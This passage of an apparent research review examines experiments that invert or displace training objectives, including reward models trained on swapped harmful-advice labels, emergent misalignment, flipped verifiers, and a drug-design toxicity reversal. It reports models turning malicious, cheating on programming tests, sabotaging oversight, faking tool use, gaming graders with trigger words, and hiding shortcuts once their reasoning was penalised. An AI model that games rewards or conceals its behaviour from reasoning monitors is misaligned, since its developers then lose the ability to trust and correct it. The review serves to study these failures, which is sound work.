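where each score is the average share of mutants killed. For balancing a pole on a cart, the simplest task, sensitivity was 0.11 or 0.18, depending on the learning algorithm. For landing a spacecraft, parking a car and controlling a humanoid robot, it ranged from 0.50 to 1. An earlier tool, RLMutation, never exceeded 0.04 on the two tasks where the researchers could compare them.

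Sensitivity can be high even when the strong tests, which are designed to find failures, miss most of the bugs. On the humanoid task, the hardest setting, one algorithm reached the maximum sensitivity of 1 because the weak tests killed no mutants, but the strong tests killed only 17% on average.

The method also has a rule that would probably exclude an inverted objective. Thomas and colleagues discard a mutant as trivial if it fails from more than 90% of the starting positions that the normal agent can handle, because almost any test would catch it. An agent rewarded for dropping the pole would fail from nearly every position. The rule makes sense for comparing sets of tests in a simulator, where success has a fixed definition and the program always checks it. A fluent language model with a reversed reward would be as easy to catch only if its developers tested for the goal they intended.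 RFT-FaultBench, a newer benchmark with 16 types of planted fault, brings the approach closer to language models.

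## Experiments that reverse a preference or a harm score on purpose

Safety researchers have run experiments that deliberately reward a model for behavior its developers would want to prevent. The code has no bug, but the model gets much the same training signal as it would from a sign error or swapped columns. The experiments can show whether a model with an inverted objective stays fluent, and how far the inversion spreads beyond the examples that caused it. They don't measure how often programmers invert an objective by accident, because the researchers chose the fault and sometimes adjusted the set-up until it worked.

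### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Puri and Prakash's inverted reward models are the closest match to an ordinary bug. They started with two state-of-the-art reward models from the same laboratory, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Qwen3-8B, both already trained on 26 million preference pairs. They then trained each model for a single pass on 1,000 medical or financial pairs with swapped labels.

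One medical pair concerns a two-year-old who has just had her first seizure, with a fever. Both answers describe a probable febrile seizure, but the sound one says a doctor needs to see her that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to hospital. About half of the harmful answers recommend something dangerous, and the rest discourage something necessary.

A reward model could score well on such pairs without learning anything about harm, for instance by preferring the shorter answer. Its objective would then be displaced but look inverted. Puri and Prakash guarded against this by matching the answers for length and hedging words such as "usually". The questions state no plan or belief, so the model couldn't succeed by favouring answers that agree with the user. Different language models wrote the training and test pairs, which rules out a preference for one writer's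 style.

Both models went from never scoring the harmful answer higher to usually doing so, even in the seven fields of advice that the training had left out:

| Reward model | Trained on | Harmful answer preferred in the other seven fields | Change on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Medicine | 86.0% | −5.3 points |
| Llama | Finance | 97.3% | −4.8 points |
| Qwen | Medicine | 91.4% | −3.5 points |
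| Qwen | Finance | 95.1% | −3.1 points |

In one respect, reversing the ranking was harder here than it would be in a real accident, because the 1,000 pairs had to overturn what the models had already learned from 26 million pairs. A team that swapped its columns from the start would have no earlier ranking to overturn.

However, the four models still chose correctly on 82% to 90% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a drop of 7 to 12 points. Puri and Prakash conclude that the models had learned to prefer plausible bad advice, which is narrower than preferring harm in general.

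A second test supports this, using 800 pairs of answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The Llama model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. For the Qwen model, the figures were 24% and 51%. Most of the transfer came from questions that resemble requests for advice. The financially trained Qwen model preferred the harmful answer every time when the question came from a user who had had enough of their husband, but only 13% of the time when the question was about historical figures. A policy trained with such a reward model might therefore give terrible advice even if the opinions it expresses are acceptable.

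### A control that rewarded politeness

Any narrow training might disturb a reward model, whatever its labels. To check, Puri and Prakash trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as preferred. The Llama control then preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from zero. The figure was 19% when they updated all the model's parameters instead of a small add-on.

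The swapped labels therefore account for most of the effect, but not all of it. Puri and Prakash found that the politer answers also tended to be vaguer, longer and more hedged. The harmful answers in the test were more reassuring and more hedged than the sound ones, so a preference for gentle, vague answers would sometimes favour them. On the open-ended questions, the control almost never preferred the harmful answer. The control is a small example of a displaced objective, since a developer who rewarded only politeness would also have produced a slight preference for harmful medical answers.

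### How the ranking turned over

A reward model condenses a prompt and response into a long list of numbers at the last token. One can picture the list as an arrow. The final layer holds another arrow, and the score depends on the angle between the two: it is positive below 90° and negative above. Puri and Prakash measured the average arrow for sound and for harmful answers. In the Llama model, the angles were:

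| Training | Sound answers | Harmful answers | Average lead of the sound answer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9° | 92.8° | 37.1 |
| Politeness | 89.9° | 91.1° | 3.0 |
| Medicine, labels swapped | 90.0° | 89.0° | −2.6 |
| Finance, labels swapped | 90.3° | 88.9° | −3.6 |

All three kinds of training, including the harmless one, brought the two directions almost together. Only training on swapped labels turned them past each other, and by little more than one degree. The final layer's own direction hardly moved.

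After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap between the Llama model's two angles had shrunk by 70%, but the model still preferred the sound answer in more than 90% of pairs. To anyone who stopped the faulty run then, the model would have looked like a weakened reward model rather than one on its way to inversion. Puri and Prakash don't claim that the arrows have to come together before the ranking can reverse, but they propose an experiment to test whether they do.

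The inverted reward models put harmful answers only about 3 points ahead, whereas the original put sound answers 37 points ahead. In RLHF with the same β, the KL penalty would therefore keep a policy trained on the inverted scores much closer to the reference model. Rescaling the scores, as OpenAI's GPT-2 code did, would remove most of that protection. Nobody has trained a policy on these inverted reward models, so the harm they would pass on is still a prediction.

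### The same pairs in a language model

Puri and Prakash also used the 1,000 pairs to train the language models from which the two reward models had been built. Supervised fine-tuning used only the harmful answers, and DPO used the full pairs. The measure of preference was which answer the model considered more probable per token:

| Base model | Before training | Supervised | DPO | Reward model |
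|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 25% | 54–56% | 67–71% | 88–98% |
| Qwen | 23% | 46–47% | 30–31% | 92–96% |

Puri and Prakash take this to mean that reward models are easier to invert. The comparison is a little unfair, because a reward model is trained only to rank answers, whereas the probability of a text depends on its wording as well as its advice. That may be why the untouched language models "preferred" a quarter of the harmful answers. The models' written answers are more informative. On the open-ended questions, supervised training led to harmful answers 1.2% to 8% of the time, while the DPO models gave none in 800 attempts.

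These runs also test a negative β, which in the usual DPO loss is equivalent to swapping the labels and should invert the objective. One pass through 1,000 pairs moved the Llama model past the halfway mark but barely changed the Qwen model. The theory describes the end of training, and a short run with this bug might change the model too little for anyone to look for the bug.

### When bad training spreads

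When reward models trained on medical pairs come to prefer bad legal advice, that is a case of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, in language models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

The answers in that experiment were themselves bad, so it involved no sign error. It is still relevant to sign errors because a reversed reward usually covers only one quality, such as politeness or accuracy, and emergent misalignment suggests that the damage may spread to other qualities.

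*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice in eight fields. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

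These models can remain fluent. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers were coherent. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, including harmless ones, some versions became both garbled and apparently malicious within ten steps. Once they excluded versions that were too incoherent, misalignment fell below 1%.

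To find out why narrow training spreads, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that ideally match recognisable concepts. They found one feature that, in ordinary text, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Turning it up also made the original model better at predicting the wrong advice in every field. Training on bad car advice can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening a character who gives bad advice about everything. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes such characters as "personas" that a model learns from its training text.

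This helps to explain how so little training can produce a coherent villain. The model has already learned how villains talk during pretraining, so the later training only has to select one. But *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) leaves open whether the model can shift towards a harmful character without losing some of its ability to keep characters apart.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread as broad but uneven across test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o's average rate of misaligned answers rose with the proportion of insecure code in its training data. But on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate proportion, and on others it jumped at a threshold.

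Bad examples and reversed scores have different effects when they make up only part of the training data. A policy still learns the right goal when a random quarter of its rewards are reversed, but supervised training on a mix of good and bad answers teaches the model to imitate both. Wang and colleagues found that even fairly low proportions of wrong answers could cause broad misalignment.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid improvement disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.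 They did reproduce emergent misalignment itself, so their result mainly weakens precise claims about how quickly it appears and disappears. It also suggests that matching lengths in the reward-model experiment was a sensible precaution.

### Graders that reward bad answers

Fine-tuning shows a model thousands of complete bad answers, whereas a reversed reward gives it only a single number for each answer it writes. Wang and colleagues tested whether that is enough. They used o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a version of it trained without safety data. Another OpenAI model, o1, graded the answers, with instructions to reward inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance, or code with security holes. In the comparison runs, o1 had instructions to reward accurate advice and secure code.

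The models in the comparison runs soon reached the highest reward and never became misaligned. With the reversed instructions, all but one model eventually reached the highest reward too, and their answers to unrelated questions became increasingly malicious. Some adopted what they called a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. The model that didn't reach the highest reward was standard o3-mini with the grader that rewarded bad health advice. Its training collapsed, and it never earned much reward and showed no misalignment.

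The models wrote more nonsense as training continued, so Wang and colleagues reported the last checkpoint at which no more than 5% of answers were garbled or off-topic, or no more than 15% when they also counted refusals and absurd replies. Their misaligned models are fluent partly because the researchers selected for fluency. The decline in coherence resembles what can happen with a reversed reward, where the model writes fluently for a while before its text degenerates. A team that found its bug only the next morning would have the final checkpoint, whose output might no longer be readable.

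The version without safety training became considerably more misaligned than standard o3-mini. GPT-4o showed no such difference under supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen answers the model already gives.

Work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) on open-weight models supports the same conclusion. According to Puri and Prakash's summary, GRPO with a language model as grader caused stronger misalignment than supervised training on the same number of samples, and even rewards that seemed harmless caused misalignment. But the GRPO training first needed a short round of supervised fine-tuning, presumably because a well-behaved model writes so few bad answers that every answer in a group gets the same score, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce. An accidental reversal would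 not include that fine-tuning. A reversed reward model might not need it, because it gives graded scores and some answer in the group is always slightly worse than the rest.

A reversed reward can quickly override a model's trained values. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, for answering harmful requests written in one particular form, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain words. Within 60 steps, its rate of harmful answers to requests in that form rose from 8% to 82%. The rate for plain requests barely changed, but the penalty was meant to keep it down, so the result is weak evidence of how far an accidental reversal would spread.

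Khursheed and colleagues trained other copies of the model extensively on a written set of rules, including one to avoid harm. After the same 60 steps, these copies gave harmful answers 60% of the time, and by step 120 they had nearly caught up with the unprotected model. A copy whose rules left out harm changed about as slowly, so the rule against harm did not cause the delay. By the end, 92% of the rule-trained models' harmful answers followed reasoning that their rules didn't apply.

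Rewarding a displaced goal gives less consistent results. Wang and colleagues examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on programming tests about 80% of the time. It scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, though it was more likely than a comparison model to sabotage oversight and to pretend to have used tools it didn't have. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which averaged four or five reinforcement-learning runs for each setting, found that learning to cheat increased misalignment on its own tests. The results are compatible because the tests measure different behaviour, but they make it hard to predict what a model will do beyond the task on which it learned to cheat.

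### Reversing one term in a drug-design system

*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) describes a deliberate reversal in drug-discovery software. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had a program that proposed new molecules and scored them, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. Organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland invited the company to talk about misuse of AI in drug discovery. To prepare for the talk, its researchers turned the penalty into a reward. Within hours, the program had generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic.

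The score also had a term for predicted biological activity, and the researchers did not change its sign. The GPT-2 incident was structurally similar, since the KL penalty apparently kept working. Both systems also kept the part that had learned what ordinary output looks like. The program's list included existing chemical weapons, so at least some of its output was real chemistry rather than gibberish.

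*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug-discovery methods, describes such generators as "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise". It also notes that nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the experiment showed how easily the search could change direction, but not how poisonous its results were. The researchers also used expert knowledge, and a stray minus sign on its own might have produced a less dangerous list.

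## Experiments that flip a right-or-wrong grader

A programmer could reverse a verifier, the right-or-wrong grader for mathematics and programming, by typing `!=` instead of `==`. Training might then produce a model whose tidy working reliably leads to a false answer. Researchers have rarely reversed a verifier completely, but many have deliberately added errors to one, sometimes so many that it did worse than chance. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens.

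### How errors shrink or reverse the signal

A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it rewards. Its false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two in a number that statisticians call Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J turns out to multiply the average learning signal. A right answer earns 1 unless the verifier rejects it, so its average reward is 1 minus the false-negative rate. A wrong answer's average reward is the false-positive rate. The gap between the two is J. If a share p of the model's answers to a question are wrong, the average reward for the whole group is

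(1 − false-negative rate) − J · p

GRPO subtracts this average from every reward, which leaves a right answer with an average advantage of J · p and a wrong answer with −J · (1 − p). A perfect verifier has J = 1, so verifier errors multiply both advantages by J.

When a verifier flips a random share of its verdicts, both error rates equal that share:

| Verdicts flipped | J | Average signal |
|---|---|---|
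| 40% | 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 | A fifth of the normal strength, right direction |
| 50% | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | None |
| 100% | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | Full strength, wrong direction |

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This can't change the sign, but it can weaken the signal further. If the model gets a question wrong nine times in ten, flipping 40% of the grader's verdicts at random leaves about 12% of the normal signal instead of 20%, because the flips increase the spread of the rewards.

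A completely reversed verifier would also have little effect at first on questions the model almost always answers correctly. If the model is right 99% of the time, a group of eight answers contains a wrong one only about 8% of the time. The other groups give GRPO no training signal because all their rewards are equal.

### Just below zero

Rad and colleagues predict from this formula that wrong answers die out whenever J is above zero, and that verifier noise only slows this. When J is zero, the model should drift without improving. When J is below zero, wrong answers should take over.

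They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using GRPO and 10,239 Python programming problems. The verifier ran each program against tests, and the code then flipped some verdicts at random. There was no KL penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, the averages over five runs were:

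| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of every result fits the prediction, but the size of the last one doesn't. A J of −0.1 is a tenth of the strength of a full reversal, yet it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while a J of 0.3 added only two or three points. Part of the reason may be that working programs are easier to break than to write. Rad and colleagues also suggest that a failing model may write responses that run past the 4,000-token limit. The training software gives unfinished responses a reward of zero, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

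Solving only 0.16% of problems doesn't establish that a model is skilfully wrong, because a program fails its tests whether it has one subtle error, stops halfway or is gibberish. The remark about overlong responses hints at degeneration. The theory suggests fluent errors instead, because below zero the most common mistake on each question should crowd out all the others, and a fluent model's most common mistake is presumably fluent.

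The lowest J in these experiments was −0.1, so none of them tested a full reversal. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a closer test, which used rubrics (lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade an answer). Training on negated rubrics cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas incomplete rubrics did much less damage. Again, the score alone doesn't show whether the model was competently doing the opposite of what was wanted or just producing useless answers.

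A KL penalty should make the outcome more orderly. Rad and colleagues calculate that with a penalty and a negative J, the share of wrong answers rises but settles below 100%. For example, if the reference model is right 60% of the time and β is 0.5, the formula for the best policy gives 17% right answers under a reversed verifier. The wrong answers read like the reference model's ordinary mistakes, so the mathematical optimum in any pipeline that keeps the penalty is a model that gives fluent wrong answers.

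### Flipping 40% of the questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) chose questions at random and reversed the reward for every answer to them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and no KL penalty. With rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%. With a clean verifier, it reached 75.9%.

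Training failed with 50% of questions flipped. Lv and colleagues call this a collapse, but Gupta and Joshi read it as a failure to learn, which the theory predicts when J is zero. Llama-3.1-8B is harder for the theory to explain. It reportedly collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, where J was 0.4 and learning should only have been slower. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning.

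They also suggest that rewarding so many wrong answers did little harm because the reasoning in those answers was still worth imitating. To test this, they stopped grading answers and instead rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it reached the length limit, in one case after it had already found the right answer. The reward for phrases had given the model a displaced objective that happened to coincide with the intended one for a while. The result also suggests that much of the climb from 5% came from learning to lay out a solution, which a model can learn even from a badly broken grader.

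Lv and colleagues considered flips of individual answers too mild to be worth testing. Another team's results, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, suggest that these flips are more damaging than flips of whole groups. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Those runs used programming problems and a different training set-up, so neither result settles which kind of flip does more harm.

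### Training on nothing but wrong answers

A team can also keep the verifier unchanged and give it a wrong answer key. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems for which every answer in the key was a mistake the same model had made earlier. The verifier therefore rejected every right answer and rewarded a wrong one only if it matched the key.

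The false-negative rate here is 100%, so J equals minus the false-positive rate and can't be above zero. The model's average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, which means it matched the key often, so J must have been well below zero. Its accuracy should then have fallen towards zero, by the reasoning that fits the Python experiments.

Instead the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. Its scores were level with, or slightly below, those of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. On MATH-500 it did about as well as the untrained model when each had one attempt. Given several attempts per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. Its solutions were 5% to 24% shorter than those of the model trained on correct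 labels.

In this case, a negative J left a fluent model whose objective, judging by its scores, was still to answer correctly. Zhu and Kang describe a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model earns reward for what it already tends to write and stops exploring. This would explain why the errors didn't spread to test problems. The model's most likely answer to each training problem was wrong, and the reward reinforced the habit of giving its most likely answer, which is often correct on a test problem.

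Random labels did more damage. When the key contained random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Right answers received no reward here too, but the few rewards went to guesses that matched the key by chance and were unrelated to the problem.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

All the flips in the Python experiments were random, so the model had no way to seek them out. Real verifiers tend to make the same mistake every time they meet the same feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such mistakes into a verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and then measured how often each gave the right answer:

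| What the verifier got wrong | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models still learned to add when half the wrong answers were rewarded at random, but rewarding the word "python" ruined their arithmetic. The model wrote neat code for the sum and then made up the output, rather than just inserting the word into an otherwise normal solution. For the example above, it reported about −33.05 when the answer is 79.637.

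The objective here is displaced, not inverted, because right answers still earned full reward. The result resembles the skilfully wrong model that a reversed verifier might produce, but this model had learned to write things that look like Python, and wrong sums came with them. A rule based on the sign of J would not have predicted this either. The verifier never rejected a right answer, so J was 1 minus the false-positive rate. J therefore started high and could fall to zero but not below, and the rule would have predicted stalled learning at worst.

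Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with conditional advantage, their measure of how far answers containing the trigger score above or below average under a perfect verifier. Answers that begin with "Certainly" tend to be correct, so rewarding the word does limited harm, whereas answers containing Python code tend to be wrong because the model can't run the code. The trigger also has to appear often enough for training to reinforce it. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" trained as if the verifier were perfect. When the faulty rule applied only half the time, the base models no longer exploited it either.

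Further runs with three-word triggers show that telling collapse from a displaced objective requires reading the output, because accuracy can be the same in both cases. Rewarding "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, caused a collapse in which the model repeatedly copied out the instructions and never reached an answer. Its accuracy was 2%, the same as that of the OLMo model, which had a displaced objective and wrote fluent pseudo-code.

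Systematically rejecting correct answers did less harm than systematically accepting wrong ones. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to do arithmetic in Chinese. OLMo kept writing in English but padded its answers with repeated words, which made the language detector misclassify them. Both models improved at arithmetic after a delay.

Accidental faults can have either kind of result. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tests weak enough to pass some buggy programs. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but these programs did not become more common during training, and accuracy on separate problems hardly changed. Results have been worse with language models as verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a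 correct answer. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### Random rewards that seemed to work

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. If a J of zero means no learning, random rewards should have produced no gain. Training on incorrect labels raised Qwen's score by as much as 24 points. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the same training, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

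Shao and colleagues suspect that random rewards have an effect because of the clip that limits each update. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so without a clip the pushes cancel. But a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by only about 11% before it reaches 1, so a 20% limit restricts only how far it can fall. Training then strengthens whatever the model already does most. For Qwen, this included reasoning in the style of computer code, which is correlated with correct answers in that model.

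Others suspect contamination: the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have seen. A third group argues that the clip's bias is too small to matter, and that strong models benefit from random rewards because they write few wrong answers for those rewards to reinforce.

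Two replies from 2026 complicate these findings. Zhu and Kang rechecked the incorrect labels and found that at least 16.4% were correct, either because a problem had several valid answers or because the checking software had missed an equivalent form. Without those examples, the gap to clean training was 9 points, compared with the less than 5 that Shao and colleagues had reported. This weakens the claim about incorrect labels but doesn't affect the coin-toss result, because coin-toss rewards don't use labels.

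Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. They also took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one saved shortly before it began training on more selective data and one shortly after, and trained both on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With a different set of responses, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points. Because both versions were trained on the same responses each time, response quality can't explain the gap between them.

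The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and one of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%. They conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has but seldom uses. Their highest scores come from the best of many runs, though, and the averages are much lower, because random rewards change each run differently and only a few improve greatly.

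These results are consistent with the derivation of J, which describes only the average signal from the verifier, but they mean that the starting model can affect the outcome more than that signal does. A team whose verifier had broken completely could watch a familiar benchmark rise by 20 points and see no reason to look for a bug.

### Is "wrong" too vague a goal?

Models rewarded for harmful advice often became malicious but stayed fluent, whereas models trained with faulty verifiers mostly became useless or changed little. One explanation is that a reversed harm score can select a character the model can already produce, while being wrong doesn't correspond to any particular character. An arithmetic problem has one right answer and endless wrong ones, and a reversed verifier gives the same reward for a subtle mistake, the number 0 or an empty response. Training should then drift towards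 whichever wrong answer is easiest to produce.

People who have tried to train models to make skilful mistakes seem to expect this. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes a model trained to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers, as practice material for other models. The reward favours wrong answers but also includes scores for plausible reasoning and correct format. Without the format score, the model could be wrong simply by making its answer impossible to extract. The generator in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* earns a point for a wrong step only if a second model fails to detect the error, and nothing otherwise. These designs are evidence of what experienced researchers were guarding against, but they don't show how a plain reversal would turn out.

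Zhu and Kang's experiment also fits the explanation, since thousands of separate mistakes did not produce a habit of being wrong. But the habit of trusting a first guess explains this result equally well, so the experiment is weak support.

The main evidence against the explanation comes from Wang and colleagues, who instructed graders to reward inaccurate advice on health, law and cars. Nearly all of their models learned, at least for a time, to give these wrong answers in readable prose. But bad medical advice is close to harm, and the grader was a language model that assessed the whole answer. A verifier for mathematics usually checks only the last line. The explanation may therefore hold for graders that check only the final answer, but fail for graders that also assess the rest.

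If so, the outcome of a reversed verifier depends on which line of code contains the mistake. A typical verifier looks like this:

```
answer = extract(text)
if answer is None:
    return 0
return 1 if answer == reference else 0
```

If the grader's last line uses `!=`, text without an answer still gets no reward, so the model must give wrong answers to be rewarded. It might still learn to answer 0 every time. If the mistake comes later, and the training code uses 1 minus the returned value, text without an answer gets full reward, so gibberish scores as well as a plausible wrong answer.

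A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model with the same penalty and number of steps, one with a reversed mathematics verifier and the other with a reversed harm score, and then rate the coherence of their answers. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

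## Reported pipeline faults that displaced a model's goal without inverting it

Some of the best-documented accidents in recent training pipelines involved no sign errors. The policy learned to do something its developers hadn't asked for because either the grader received the wrong text or the reward summed components that were easier to earn than the goal. Other faults didn't change the goal and only made the model worse at achieving it.

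### A judge that never received the story

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., ICLR 2025) reports that ordinary RLHF can make a model better at convincing people without making it correct more often. In one of its two tasks, the policy reads a story, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice, and a reward model scores the result. During PPO training, the score rose while the share of correct answers fell from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

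Other researchers reran the code to build on the work and found that their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The checkpoint from which PPO training started already answered B 88.5% of the time. They then read the code and found text missing in two places.

The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. It could therefore score how convincing an argument sounded, but not whether the answer was right. The policy received the story, but the code cut it off after 482 tokens, although the model, Llama 2, accepts 4,096. The reviewers used GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones. By its assessment, 88.6% of the cut stories in the training set no longer contained enough information to settle the question. On most questions, then, the policy could only guess and make up evidence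 for its guess, and the reward model could not detect this.

Youden's index (J) is the rate at which a verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The judge here can't tell them apart, so J is about zero and a right answer gets no more reward than a wrong one. The score still depends on how the argument sounds, so the policy learns to improve that instead. The objective was displaced rather than inverted, because a reward that favoured wrong answers should have pushed accuracy towards zero, and accuracy instead settled at the level of guessing.

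The reviewers repaired the pipeline with three changes. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered. They also ran a control with the new model and prompts but without the missing text:

| Set-up | Story | Accuracy | Did accuracy fall as the score rose? |
|---|---|---|---|
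| Original | Cut for the policy, withheld from the reward model | About 52% before training, 50% after | Yes, slightly |
| New model and prompts | Cut and withheld as before | Close to chance | No |
| New model and prompts | Complete for both | 49% before training, 72% after | No |

The last two rows differ only in the story, so restoring it accounts for nearly all of the rise to 72%. The first two rows both lack the story and differ in the model and the prompts, yet accuracy fell only in the first. In their summary, the reviewers attribute the policy's gaming of the score entirely to the missing story, but their own control doesn't support that. The missing story may have been necessary, but the older model or the older prompts must also have contributed, unless the difference is noise, which is possible because accuracy fell by only two points.

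Nobody ran Llama 2 with complete stories, because they would not have fit. The reviewers think it very unlikely that the older model would have kept gaming the score if it could have received so much reward for correct answers. That seems reasonable, but it is a guess. Each of their runs took eight processors about three days, so they tested only one of the two reward models that Wen and colleagues had used for this task. They also did not repeat the study with human judges, which is the basis for the claim about misleading people.

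In the paper's other task, programming, the code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit might lead a policy to write dense programs that people find hard to check, which is one of the behaviours the paper reports. The reviewers did not retrain on this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

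Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article before judging an answer about it, so withholding the story imitates a realistic judge, and that earlier experiments on AI debate had withheld it too. They added that popular training libraries commonly cut long inputs, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. The reviewers objected that judges in the earlier experiments had help, such as a tool that checked quotations against the story, and that the paper describes its pipeline as standard without mentioning that the story was withheld.

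The reply is a fair defence of withholding the story from the judge. It is a weaker defence of withholding it from the policy, because a model that lacks the information needed to answer is a poor test of whether RLHF teaches a model that has it to mislead. Whether these lines were a mistake matters a great deal for the paper's reputation, but they would have moved the policy's goal either way.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

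Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

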